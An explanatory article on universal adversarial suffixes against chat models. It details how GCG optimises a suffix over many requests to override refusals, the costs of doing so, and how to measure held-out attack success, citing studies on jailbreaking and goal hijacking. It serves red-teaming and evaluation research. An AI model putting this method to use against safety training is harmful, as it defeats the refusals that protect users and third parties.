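# Universal adversarial suffixes: training on many requests, testing on unseen ones, and measuring maximum attack success

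## Adversarial suffixes, and what it means for one to be universal

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that these models read and write. A search algorithm picks the tokens in the suffix, and the result often looks like gibberish. A *universal* suffix is one fixed string that works on many requests, including ones the search never used.

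A chat model begins as a network that predicts the next token of a text. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers and on examples of requests it should refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A refusal, like any other output, is a sequence of likely next tokens. Safety training makes the model more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with an apology than with a willing answer. A suffix attack tries to reverse those probabilities by adding text to the end of the request, without changing the model.

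The attacker controls only the user's message. The chat program wraps that message in a template, with the developer's instructions before it and a marker for the start of the reply after it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack that most later work builds on. In this attack, the request stays unchanged and the suffix follows it inside the user's message.

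Finding the suffix takes white-box access: the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how its output probabilities respond to changes in the input. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on open models for this reason. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the replies, which is enough to use a finished suffix. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up a public leaderboard that labels each attack by the access it requires, with an intermediate grade for attackers who can also read the probabilities of output tokens.

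### The loss and one step of the search

Write the whole input, template and suffix included, as the tokens $x_{1:n}$. The attacker chooses an opening of $H$ tokens that the reply should begin with, written $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$. The loss of Zou and colleagues is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is zero if the opening has a probability of one, and about 13.8 if it has a probability of one in a million. The search lowers the loss by changing only the suffix tokens.

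The target opening agrees to the request and restates it, as in "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. Targeting a complete harmful answer would tie the suffix to a single request and to one wording of the answer, when many would do. Zou and colleagues also found that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening includes the request because a suffix trained only on the first token could make "Sure" more likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

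The loss is a proxy for compliance because it covers only the first $H$ tokens of the reply. A low loss makes compliance likely but does not guarantee it.

The search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). With a suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of tens of thousands, there are hundreds of thousands of ways to change one token, far too many to try at every step. One step of GCG therefore goes as follows.

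1. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each suffix position. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token went there. The most promising candidates at each position form a shortlist.
2. It draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each altered suffix, which gives the exact loss.
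3. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and the next step starts from there.

The exact check matters because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is not a tiny change. GCG differs from an older method, AutoPrompt, mainly in that it considers swaps at every position in each step, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. With the same number of swaps tested per step, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt.

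Mazeika and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 20 minutes per request for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A per-prompt attack, which optimises a new suffix for each request, would therefore need about 33 hours for a hundred requests. A single suffix that worked for all of them would need only one search, although that search has to account for every request the attacker trains it on.

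### Attack success rate, and the sets of requests behind it

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack is judged to succeed. Mazeika and colleagues define it as an average over test cases, and for one suffix $s$ with one attempt at each request in a set $R$ the average becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s; R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} c\big(f(r \oplus s),\, r\big)$$

where $r \oplus s$ is the request with the suffix appended, $f$ gives the model's reply, and $c$ is the judge, the rule or model that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Evaluators commonly have the model choose its most probable token each time, so that an input has only one reply.

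The attack success rate (ASR) with a suffix can include harmful replies that the model would have given without it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies with no suffix to 8% of the requests in one set and 35% in another. They therefore report the ASR with the suffix minus the ASR without it, counting negative differences as zero. For a weakly trained model, this correction can remove most of the measured ASR.

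Three benchmarks supply most of the requests in this literature:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their own attack, has 500 harmful instructions, alongside a separate collection of 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, with an official division into 100 for validation and 410 for testing.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much.

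Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so testing an AdvBench-trained suffix on JailbreakBench may reuse some requests the suffix was trained on.

### From universal images to universal text

The word "universal" came into this field from work on image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that would change a classifier's label when added to almost any photograph. Besides a limit on the size of $v$, they required that

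$$\Pr\big[\,k(x+v) = k(x)\,\big] \leq \delta$$

where $x$ is an image drawn at random from the distribution of natural images, $k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it, and $\delta$ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. The condition is about the whole distribution, so checking it takes images that played no part in building the pattern. For the network ResNet-152, a pattern built on 10,000 images fooled the classifier on 85.4% of those images and on 84.0% of a separate 50,000. Patterns also worked on other networks, though less well: one built for the network VGG-19 fooled it on 77.8% of images and five other networks on between 53.6% and 73.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such patterns "doubly universal", across data and across networks, and measured the two properties separately.

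Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, carried the idea over to text. In place of a pattern of pixels they searched for a few tokens to attach to any input, choosing those that minimised the average loss over a dataset:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t} \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y}, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv}; \mathbf{t})\big)\right]$$

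Here $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ is the trigger, $\mathbf{t}$ an input from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, and $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Such triggers were a practical security worry because an attacker can share one, and whoever receives it can use it without having the model or any skill.

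A universal string may not need training on many inputs. When they attacked GPT-2, an early text generator, they got similar results without including any user inputs in the optimisation. GPT-2 had no trained refusals to overcome, so this is only weak evidence about chat models.

### Three claims under one name

The phrase "universal and transferable" covers at least three claims about a suffix, and each needs its own test. The first is that the suffix works on the request and model it was optimised on. Generalisation across requests means it works on new requests to the same model. Transfer across models means it works on a model that took no part in the search. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) calls suffixes "transferable" when they succeed on new prompts and new models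 alike.

Zou and colleagues reported numbers for all three.

| Claim | Requests in the test | Model in the test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked request | 100, each with its own suffix | Same as in the search | 99% on Vicuna-7B, 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Generalisation across requests | 100 new ones, one suffix trained on 25 others | Same as in the search | 98% on Vicuna-7B, 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
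| Transfer across models | 388 new ones, one suffix trained on 25 others | Different | 47.4% on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4, 1.8% on Claude 2 |

In the Llama-2 column, a suffix trained on other requests had a higher success rate (84%) than suffixes optimized for each request (56%). The two tests used different requests, which may account for part of the gap. A failed per-prompt run means that the search did not find a working suffix in the steps it had, but one may still exist. The success rate on the attacked request is therefore not an upper limit on the other two rates.

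In the transfer row, both the model and the requests are new, so a low figure could come from either. The Claude 2 figure may also reflect a filter in front of the model, as Zou and colleagues suspected. All these figures are for models from 2023. Zou and colleagues had shown their results to the companies before publication and expected the published strings to stop working.

Meade and colleagues ran a cleaner test of transfer by optimising suffixes with GCG on 25 AdvBench requests and then trying them on *the same* requests with other models, 13 open models in all. Suffixes from the Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used gave an average gain of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, which steers a model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly.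 Some suffixes did transfer to models without that training, such as MPT-7B-Chat. Suffixes made for Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three suffixes optimised on the larger Llama-2 model worked on none of their own training requests after 24 hours of search. A suffix that fails on the model it was optimised on can hardly transfer to others. The failures of the Vicuna suffixes are stronger evidence, because GCG succeeds easily on Vicuna. The true success rates were probably higher than reported, since the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, missed 60.9% of harmful responses when Chao and colleagues checked it against human labels. Meade and colleagues do not claim that transferable suffixes are impossible, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5. That transfer may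 be a special case, because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies, which Zou and colleagues offered as a likely reason for the high rates on GPT-3.5.

Meade and colleagues got very different results when they kept the model fixed and changed the requests. On four models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, suffixes trained on 25 requests worked well on 25 unseen ones from AdvBench. They also worked well on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which were unlike anything in the training set. For all four models, the gain was larger on the unseen AdvBench requests than on the training requests, but the models shared one random split, so this could be because the unseen half was easier.

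Meade and colleagues therefore use "universal" in their title to refer to transfer across models. Several of their suffixes were universal in Wallace and colleagues' sense, which is that one string works for many inputs. They later retitled the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

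## Optimising one suffix over many requests

The GCG search described above lowers the loss on a single request. Multi-prompt training runs the same search on the combined loss of several requests to find one suffix that works on all of them. Zou and colleagues describe this procedure in Algorithm 2 of their paper, and most later universal attacks are variations on it.

### Algorithm 2, step by step

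The attacker starts with $m$ requests in a fixed order, a target opening for each, and an initial suffix. The loss on request $j$ when the suffix $s$ follows it is $\mathcal{L}_j(s)$. At any moment only the first $m_c$ requests are active, and $m_c$ starts at 1.

1. For each active request, the algorithm computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_j(s)$ with respect to the token at every suffix position. It clips each gradient to unit norm and adds the gradients together. The most promising tokens under this sum form the shortlist for each position.
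2. It samples single-token swaps as in the single-request search, but runs the model on every active request with every altered suffix.
3. It keeps the swap with the lowest summed loss:

$$s \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{s}} \sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j(\tilde{s})$$

4. It checks whether the new suffix succeeds on all the active requests. If it does, and some requests are still waiting, $m_c$ goes up by one.

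The loop then starts again, for 500 steps in the experiments of Zou and colleagues.

The requests share one suffix, but each keeps its own target opening, because a shared opening would again reward a suffix that makes the model ignore the request.

Zou and colleagues do not say why they clip the gradients, but clipping gives the requests roughly equal weight in the shortlist. Some requests have losses that are much more sensitive to the suffix than others. If the algorithm added the raw gradients, one such request could fill the shortlist with tokens that suit only that request. Step 3 still uses the raw losses, so a swap that lowers one request's loss by 2 beats a swap that lowers the loss of each of ten others by 0.1.

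### Three candidates and three requests

Suppose that three requests are active and the search is choosing between three altered suffixes, with these losses:

| Candidate | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

A per-prompt attack on request 1 picks suffix A, which gives that request's target opening a probability of about 90% but gives the other two openings 9% and 7%. Minimising the summed loss picks suffix B, which gives the three openings probabilities of 45%, 41% and 37%. Adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so B is the suffix most likely to produce all three openings if the model answers each request once, sampling its tokens at random.

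If the model always chooses its most probable token, as in most evaluations, B looks less reliable. A loss below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees that the model produces the opening, because the whole opening then has a probability above one half, so each token in it does too, and no other token can be more probable. A meets this condition on request 1 and C meets it on request 2. B doesn't meet it on any request, but may still work on all three. If ten tokens share the loss of 0.8 evenly, each has a probability of about 92% and the model will produce the opening. If the first token accounts for the whole loss, its probability is only 45%, and the first token of a refusal could be more probable.

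The sum can also be low when one request fails. A fourth candidate, D, might have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3. Its sum is 2.5, so the search would choose it over B, although the third opening has a probability of only 10%. The problem grows with the number of requests. For example, 24 losses of 0.1 and one of 5 average less than 0.3, even though the last opening has a probability below 1%. The success check in step 4 would detect the failure, but it would only delay adding the next request, and the search would keep minimising the same sum. In the 25-request experiment of Zou and colleagues, the finished suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 12% of its training requests.

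### Adding requests one at a time

Zou and colleagues write that adding requests gradually worked better than optimising on all of them from the start, but they give no figures. This is probably because a random string is far from working on any request, and the gradients of 25 requests may favour conflicting changes to it. A suffix that already works on one request is an easier starting point.

*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) still adds a new training request only after the current ones have succeeded, though it spreads the adversarial tokens through the request instead of putting them at the end. Other attacks don't add requests this way. *LARGO* (2025) describes one that minimises the mean loss over a random batch of ten requests. For a fixed batch, the mean ranks candidates exactly as the sum does.

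The best figures on gradual addition come from a related problem. In *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes that make a model answer any ordinary, harmless prompt with one fixed text chosen by the attacker. This differs from getting round a refusal because the suffix has to make the model ignore the user's question. They counted only word-for-word matches as successes.

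On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 50 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, Huang and colleagues' gradual method averaged 85.5% attack success over ten target texts. M-GCG, an earlier method that uses all the prompts at every step, averaged 54.3%. They measured computation by adding up the number of active prompts over all steps. M-GCG reached its limit of 25,000 on every target text, while the gradual method needed about 7,600 on average.

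However, the average doesn't show how much the results varied. M-GCG scored zero on three of the ten texts and beat the gradual method on three others. Training on all the requests at once may therefore be slow to start making progress, but no worse once it does. M-GCG is also a separate method, so the training schedule may not explain the whole gap.

Zou and colleagues' rule requires the suffix to succeed on every active request before the next one is added, so one difficult request can keep all the later ones out of training. Huang and colleagues avoid this by adding the next request once the suffix works on 80% of the active ones. They also tried other thresholds for one target text. A threshold of 50% gave a held-out ASR of 46.3%, 80% gave 92.6%, and 90% gave 93.0% but took about one and a half times as long to optimise.

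The order of the prompts also mattered, at least for search effort. For one target text, three random orders took between about 4,200 and 14,800 on the same measure, while an order that began with the prompts most similar to the target text took about 2,500. That ordering rule does not carry over directly to refusals, where each request has its own target. But an attacker who tries only one order may mistake a slow search for evidence that the model is robust.

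Adding requests gradually also makes the loss curve harder to interpret. The summed loss jumps whenever a request is added, so a suffix from step 50 can have a lower sum than one from step 400 just because fewer requests were active. To compare the two suffixes, an evaluator has to compute their losses over the same requests.

### What a universal suffix costs

Nearly all the computation in a step is spent running the model on altered suffixes, and this grows in proportion to the number of active requests. Huang and colleagues timed the parts of one step, which total about 4.6 seconds with one active prompt and 191 seconds with fifty, a ratio of 42. As a rule of thumb, training on $n$ requests takes about as much computation as $n$ single-request runs with the same number of steps.

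The attacker pays that cost once, whereas a per-prompt attack pays again for every new request. At the 20 minutes per run that Mazeika and colleagues estimate, a universal suffix trained on 25 requests compares as follows:

| Requests to attack | Per-prompt attack | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
| 25 | 8 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
| 100 | 33 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
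| 400 | 133 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |

The two break even at 25 requests, the number in the training set. Three things move that point.

Adding requests gradually reduces the compute needed to optimise the universal suffix. If the requests join at even intervals over the run, an average of 13 are active, and the break-even point falls to about 13.

Stopping each per-prompt attack when it succeeds reduces the compute it needs. Jeong and colleagues found that successful per-prompt GCG runs took 138 steps on average on Llama-2-7B and 23 on Vicuna-7B. About half of the requests on Llama-2-7B and a fifth on Vicuna-7B never succeeded. If failed runs continue to 500 steps, the average request takes roughly 310 steps on Llama-2-7B and 120 on Vicuna-7B. A universal run with 25 requests active for all 500 steps takes the equivalent of 12,500 per-prompt steps. It would use less compute than per-prompt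 attacks only after about 40 requests on Llama-2-7B and more than 100 on Vicuna-7B. On a weak model, attacking each request separately can therefore take less compute, even for a whole benchmark.

The table also assumes that both attacks break the same requests. Suppose instead that the universal suffix breaks 60% of new requests and the attacker runs a per-prompt search on the rest. For 100 requests, training takes the equivalent of 25 runs and the remaining requests take 40 more, for a total of 65 instead of 100. The break-even point is then about 42 requests.

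Optimising a suffix on one request and reusing it on all the others would take only one optimisation run. Whether multi-prompt training is worthwhile therefore depends on how much better its suffixes work on new requests.

### Why many requests might help

When a suffix is optimised on a single request, any token that makes the target opening more likely lowers the loss. Because the opening restates the request, a suffix could lower the loss simply by containing words on the same topic, but those words would help little with requests about something else. Summing the loss over many requests favours tokens that help with all of them, since tokens that suit only one request reduce the total only slightly. On this reasoning, a shared suffix should depend less on any one request's wording and work better on unseen requests.

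This hypothesis could be wrong in two ways. A shared suffix can still overfit to the training requests, because the loss doesn't include unseen ones. A suffix trained on one request may also work on others, because the easiest way to get one harmful answer may be to weaken refusals in general.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found some support for this second possibility in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest succeeded on between 20% and 60%. Training on one request can therefore produce a suffix that works on many others, though it usually doesn't. Huang and colleagues found much less transfer in goal hijacking, where 50 suffixes, each optimised on one prompt, had an average success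 rate of 0.6% on 1,000 other prompts.

If the hypothesis is right, held-out ASR should rise as the training set grows, with everything else held fixed.

### How the number and variety of requests change held-out success

Huang and colleagues ran this test for one target text on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with training sets of 10 to 80 prompts that they had chosen to differ in meaning:

| Training prompts | Held-out ASR |
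|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 76.1% |
| 40 | 86.6% |
| 50 | 92.6% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 70 | 90.7% |
| 80 | 88.2% |

The rise from 10 prompts to 40 is large, but the differences after that probably mean little. When Huang and colleagues drew 50 prompts at random five times, the results ranged from 80.0% to 90.1%, a wider spread than that between the sets of 40 and 80. The peak at 50 is therefore no reason to prefer that size, and they say that the best size needs more study.

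They also varied how much the prompts differed from one another. A suffix optimised on fifty prompts that all asked for health advice in nearly the same words had an attack success rate of 5% on held-out requests, far lower than one optimised on ten varied prompts.

Among ordinary prompts, variety made less difference. A set of 50 picked for maximum variety from a pool of 1,000 gave 92.6%, five random sets averaged 84.3%, and a set picked for low variety still gave 82.8%. A random sample of ordinary prompts seems varied enough to avoid the worst results. The danger is a training set that repeats one request in many wordings, which can happen when an evaluator fills out a small benchmark with paraphrases.

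Work on images also suggests that training on more examples improves generalisation. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes a single perturbation meant to steer a model that reads both images and text. In one setting, training on 10 images gave near-perfect success on those images but only 10% on a fixed set of 20 test images. Training on 50 raised success on the test images to 95%. The effect might differ in size for suffixes, because an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than tokens, which may make it easier to fit ten images without finding a perturbation that works on others.

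There is less evidence on refusals themselves. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) uses a modified loss to compare suffixes learned from five pairs of request and response with suffixes learned from one pair. The suffixes that generalised best to new harmful questions were more than 10% more frequent with five pairs. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the gain is modest for about five times the work per step. The result also covers only the best suffixes, so it doesn't show how much a typical suffix improves.

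The difference from goal hijacking may come from the tasks. Models refuse many different requests in similar ways, so one example may show much of what a suffix has to overcome. Replacing the answer to any question with a fixed text may take many more examples. This is a guess, because no study here ran both tasks under the same conditions.

Suffix length also matters, since more tokens leave more room to fit the training requests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes an attack on a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. Lengthening a universal suffix from 20 tokens to 25 reduced its held-out ASR to 64.1%, and lengthening it to 30 reduced it to 45.5%. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause. Huang and colleagues instead had trouble with a shorter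 suffix. They used 128 tokens, and with 64 the search did not finish within three days. The right length seems to depend on the task, and researchers cannot separate the effects of length and number of requests if they change both together.

Held-out success can also change a great deal while the training requests stay the same. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) trained suffixes on 20 harmless prompts to make models answer in German. The loss compared the model's internal activations with a target, instead of using the probability of an opening. On Gemma-2-2B, the suffix worked on 90% of the training prompts and 73% of 30 new ones. Akar then repeated the run, but paused halfway to have a larger model rewrite the suffix as readable text. Success on the new prompts rose to 97%, a gain of seven prompts, although the final loss was not much different.

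In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) changed one part of an attack on refusals at a time and tested each suffix on 100 held-out instructions. Replacing the usual "Sure, here is" target with a reply from a version of the model that no longer refused raised the median score by more than half. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median score, but results varied much more between runs. If a study changed the target or the starting text along with the number of requests, readers could easily mistake gains of this size for an effect of the training set.

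Limits on computation also make it hard to compare suffixes trained on one request with suffixes trained on many. In their comparison of search methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif cap each run at about the computation used by one original GCG run. Under such a cap, a suffix trained on 25 requests from the start gets only about one twenty-fifth as many steps as a single-request suffix. Without a cap, the same number of steps takes about 25 times the computation. Comparing at equal steps measures what the extra requests add when computation is unlimited. To test whether an attacker would do better to make 25 separate single-request runs and keep the best suffix, an evaluator has to compare at equal computation.

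## Splitting requests into training and held-out sets

An evaluator compares suffixes trained on one request with suffixes trained on many, at any budget, by how well each works on new requests. Before the search begins, the evaluator splits the available requests into a training set and a held-out set. The search uses only the training set, and the evaluator tests the finished suffix on the held-out set.

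### Why success on the training requests is not enough

Universality is a claim about a whole distribution of requests $D$, most of which nobody has written down. What matters is the probability that the suffix $s$ works on a random request from that distribution:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_D(s) = \Pr_{r \sim D}\big[\,c(f(r \oplus s),\, r) = 1\,\big]$$

If requests are sampled at random from $D$ and were not used to choose $s$, the ASR on them equals $\mathrm{ASR}_D(s)$ on average. This need not hold for the training ASR, because the search chose $s$ for its success on the training requests.

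A rough calculation shows how far apart the two rates could be. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of twenty tokens. Suppose each suffix had a 1% chance of working on any given request, independently of the other requests. The chance that a given suffix breaks all of 25 training requests would be $10^{-50}$, so about $10^{40}$ suffixes would break all 25. These suffixes would have a training ASR of 100% and an ASR of 1% on new requests.

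Real suffixes do better than this. A suffix that breaks one request is more likely to break another, and a GCG run by Zou and colleagues tried only about 256,000 strings, far too few to find such a coincidence by chance. But the gradient steers the search towards anything that lowers the training loss, whether or not it helps on other requests, so we have to measure how much of the training ASR carries over to new ones.

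### Published ways of splitting

Zou and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with 25 training requests, 100 held-out ones and 388 for tests on other models.

Later studies used other sizes. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, trained on 20 requests and tested on 50. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a stratified split of JailbreakBench, with six random requests from each of the ten categories used for training and the other four held out, for totals of 60 and 40. The attack in that paper is a trained model that writes a new prompt for each request, but the same split would suit a fixed suffix.

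Stratifying prevents any category from having almost no held-out requests. If an evaluator instead split the same 100 requests at random, with 60 for training and 40 held out, some category would have at most one held-out request about a third of the time.

It does not make the two sides equally difficult, though. The same paper reports results for GCG with a separate suffix for each request, so neither side is a training set for it. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, GCG broke 68% of the requests on the training side and 80% of those on the held-out side. The trained attacker scored 88% and 90%. Since the unseen requests were apparently easier, the trained attacker may have done slightly worse on them than it would have on training requests of equal difficulty. Running a per-prompt attack on both sides is a useful check for any split, because it roughly shows how much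 they differ in difficulty, apart from any effect of training.

### How precise a held-out ASR is

A held-out set is a sample, and a small one gives an imprecise estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

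with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself would imply. The simpler textbook formula uses the standard error at $\hat p$, which is zero when every attempt succeeds. It would therefore claim perfect certainty after 20 successes out of 20, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

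The 84% that Zou and colleagues measured on 100 held-out requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat has an interval of about 76% to 90%. Seven successes out of 22, a result that comes up below, give about 16% to 53%. The interval is widest for rates near one half:

| Held-out requests | 95% interval for an observed ASR of 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 300 | 44% to 56% |

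These intervals treat the suffix as fixed and the requests as independent random draws. They leave out variation between optimisation runs, the choice of training requests and the judge's mistakes, so the uncertainty about a *method* for finding suffixes is larger than they show.

### Gaps between training and held-out ASR

In the original experiment by Zou and colleagues, attacks succeeded almost as often on new requests as on training requests. The rates were 100% on training requests and 98% on new ones for Vicuna-7B, and 88% and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 25 training requests, each one counts for four percentage points, so the Llama-2 gap is the size of a single request. AutoPrompt, the older search method, was much weaker on Llama-2, but its rates were also nearly equal, at 36% and 35%. These results show no sign that the searches fitted their training requests at the expense of others.

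Jawad and colleagues found larger gaps with QROA, a black-box attack that only sends prompts and reads the replies. A classifier scores how harmful each reply is, and the search looks for the suffix with the highest average score over the 20 training requests. To save queries, a small neural network learns from past scores which suffixes are worth trying next. These are the results for universal suffixes when the models sampled their replies at random, at a temperature of 0.9:

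| Model | Training ASR (20 requests) | Held-out ASR (50 requests) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90% | 68% | 22 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44% | 25% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% | 11 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

The interval for GPT-4-Turbo's held-out ASR is about 54% to 79%, so the training figure of 90% clearly overstates how well that suffix works on new requests. It is less clear that overfitting is the reason. The 20 training requests are a small sample and may have been easier than average, which could explain the higher figure even if the suffix gained nothing from training on them in particular. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of two samples into an interval for their difference, puts the gap between training and held-out ASR at −1 to 38 points.

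All five gaps are in the same direction, which would be strong evidence if each model had its own random split. If the models shared one split, a single set of easy training requests could explain all five. The gap on GPT-4-Turbo also reversed in a second experiment at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token, with an ASR of 50% on the training requests and 60% on the unseen ones.

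Some of the percentages in the table cannot be simple counts, since 44% of 20 requests is 8.8 and 25% of 50 is 12.5. Jawad and colleagues may have averaged over several runs, or the sets may have differed slightly in size, but either way the Llama-2 gap is only approximate. Their measure is also lenient, because it counts a request as broken if the suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials, for example 6 out of 30. A suffix that worked one time in four on every request would count as breaking about 80% of them, although most attempts would fail.

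### New requests and new categories

A suffix can work on new requests because they resemble the training requests, so it matters how different the two sets are. Akar compared two ways of splitting harmful instructions from 22 categories. The suffixes again came from optimizing a loss that matches internal activations, this time ones that steer the model away from refusing.

One split uses one request from each category for training and another from each for testing. The other uses five requests from each of four categories for training. Its first test set has five new requests from each of those categories, and its second has five from each of four other categories. Akar scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier, which labels whether a reply carries out the request, and with a list of refusal phrases, counting any reply that contained none of them as a success.

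With one request per category, the results were:

| Model | Judge | Training (22) | Held-out (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Classifier | 45.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal phrases | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Classifier | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refusal phrases | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal phrases | 86.4% | 81.8% |

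With whole categories held out, they were:

| Model | Judge | Training (20) | New requests, same categories (20) | New categories (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Classifier | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal phrases | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Classifier | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refusal phrases | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 65% | 60% | 50% |
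| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal phrases | 85% | 90% | 80% |

In the first split, the classifier's labels show no overall gap between training and held-out requests, with 28 successes out of 66 on each side for the three models combined. From training to held-out requests, Gemma drops from 10 successes to 7, Qwen rises from 10 to 13, and Llama stays at 8. The interval for Gemma's held-out result, the 7 out of 22 mentioned above, is 16% to 53%, which includes its training rate of 45%.

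The suffixes seem to generalise. Without any suffix, the four models Akar worked with complied with 1 to 3 of 22 such requests (4.5% to 13.6%), according to the same classifier, compared with 7 to 13 for the universal suffixes on held-out requests.

In the second split, attacks across the three models succeeded on 29 of 60 training requests, 27 of 60 new requests from the same categories, and 23 of 60 from new categories. This decline is consistent with suffixes working slightly less well on unfamiliar subjects. However, the total drop is six successes, most runs in the study used a single random seed, and the new categories may be harder. Training again with the two groups of categories swapped would help show whether difficulty or novelty caused the drop.

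The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. For Gemma, the attack success rate is 30% on both familiar and new categories when measured with the classifier, but it falls from 85% on familiar categories to 60% on new ones when measured by checking for refusal phrases.

The two tables can't show whether training on many categories is better than training on a few, because the test requests differ. The results also go in opposite directions for Qwen and Llama. Qwen's held-out ASR, as scored by the classifier, was 59% in the first split and 35% on new categories in the second, while Llama's was 36% and 50%.

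### A universal attack with no held-out set

Some studies report universal success without testing on new requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) replaces GCG's token swaps with a continuous search. Each position in the suffix holds a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the search adjusts all the distributions together. The most probable token at each position gives the final string.

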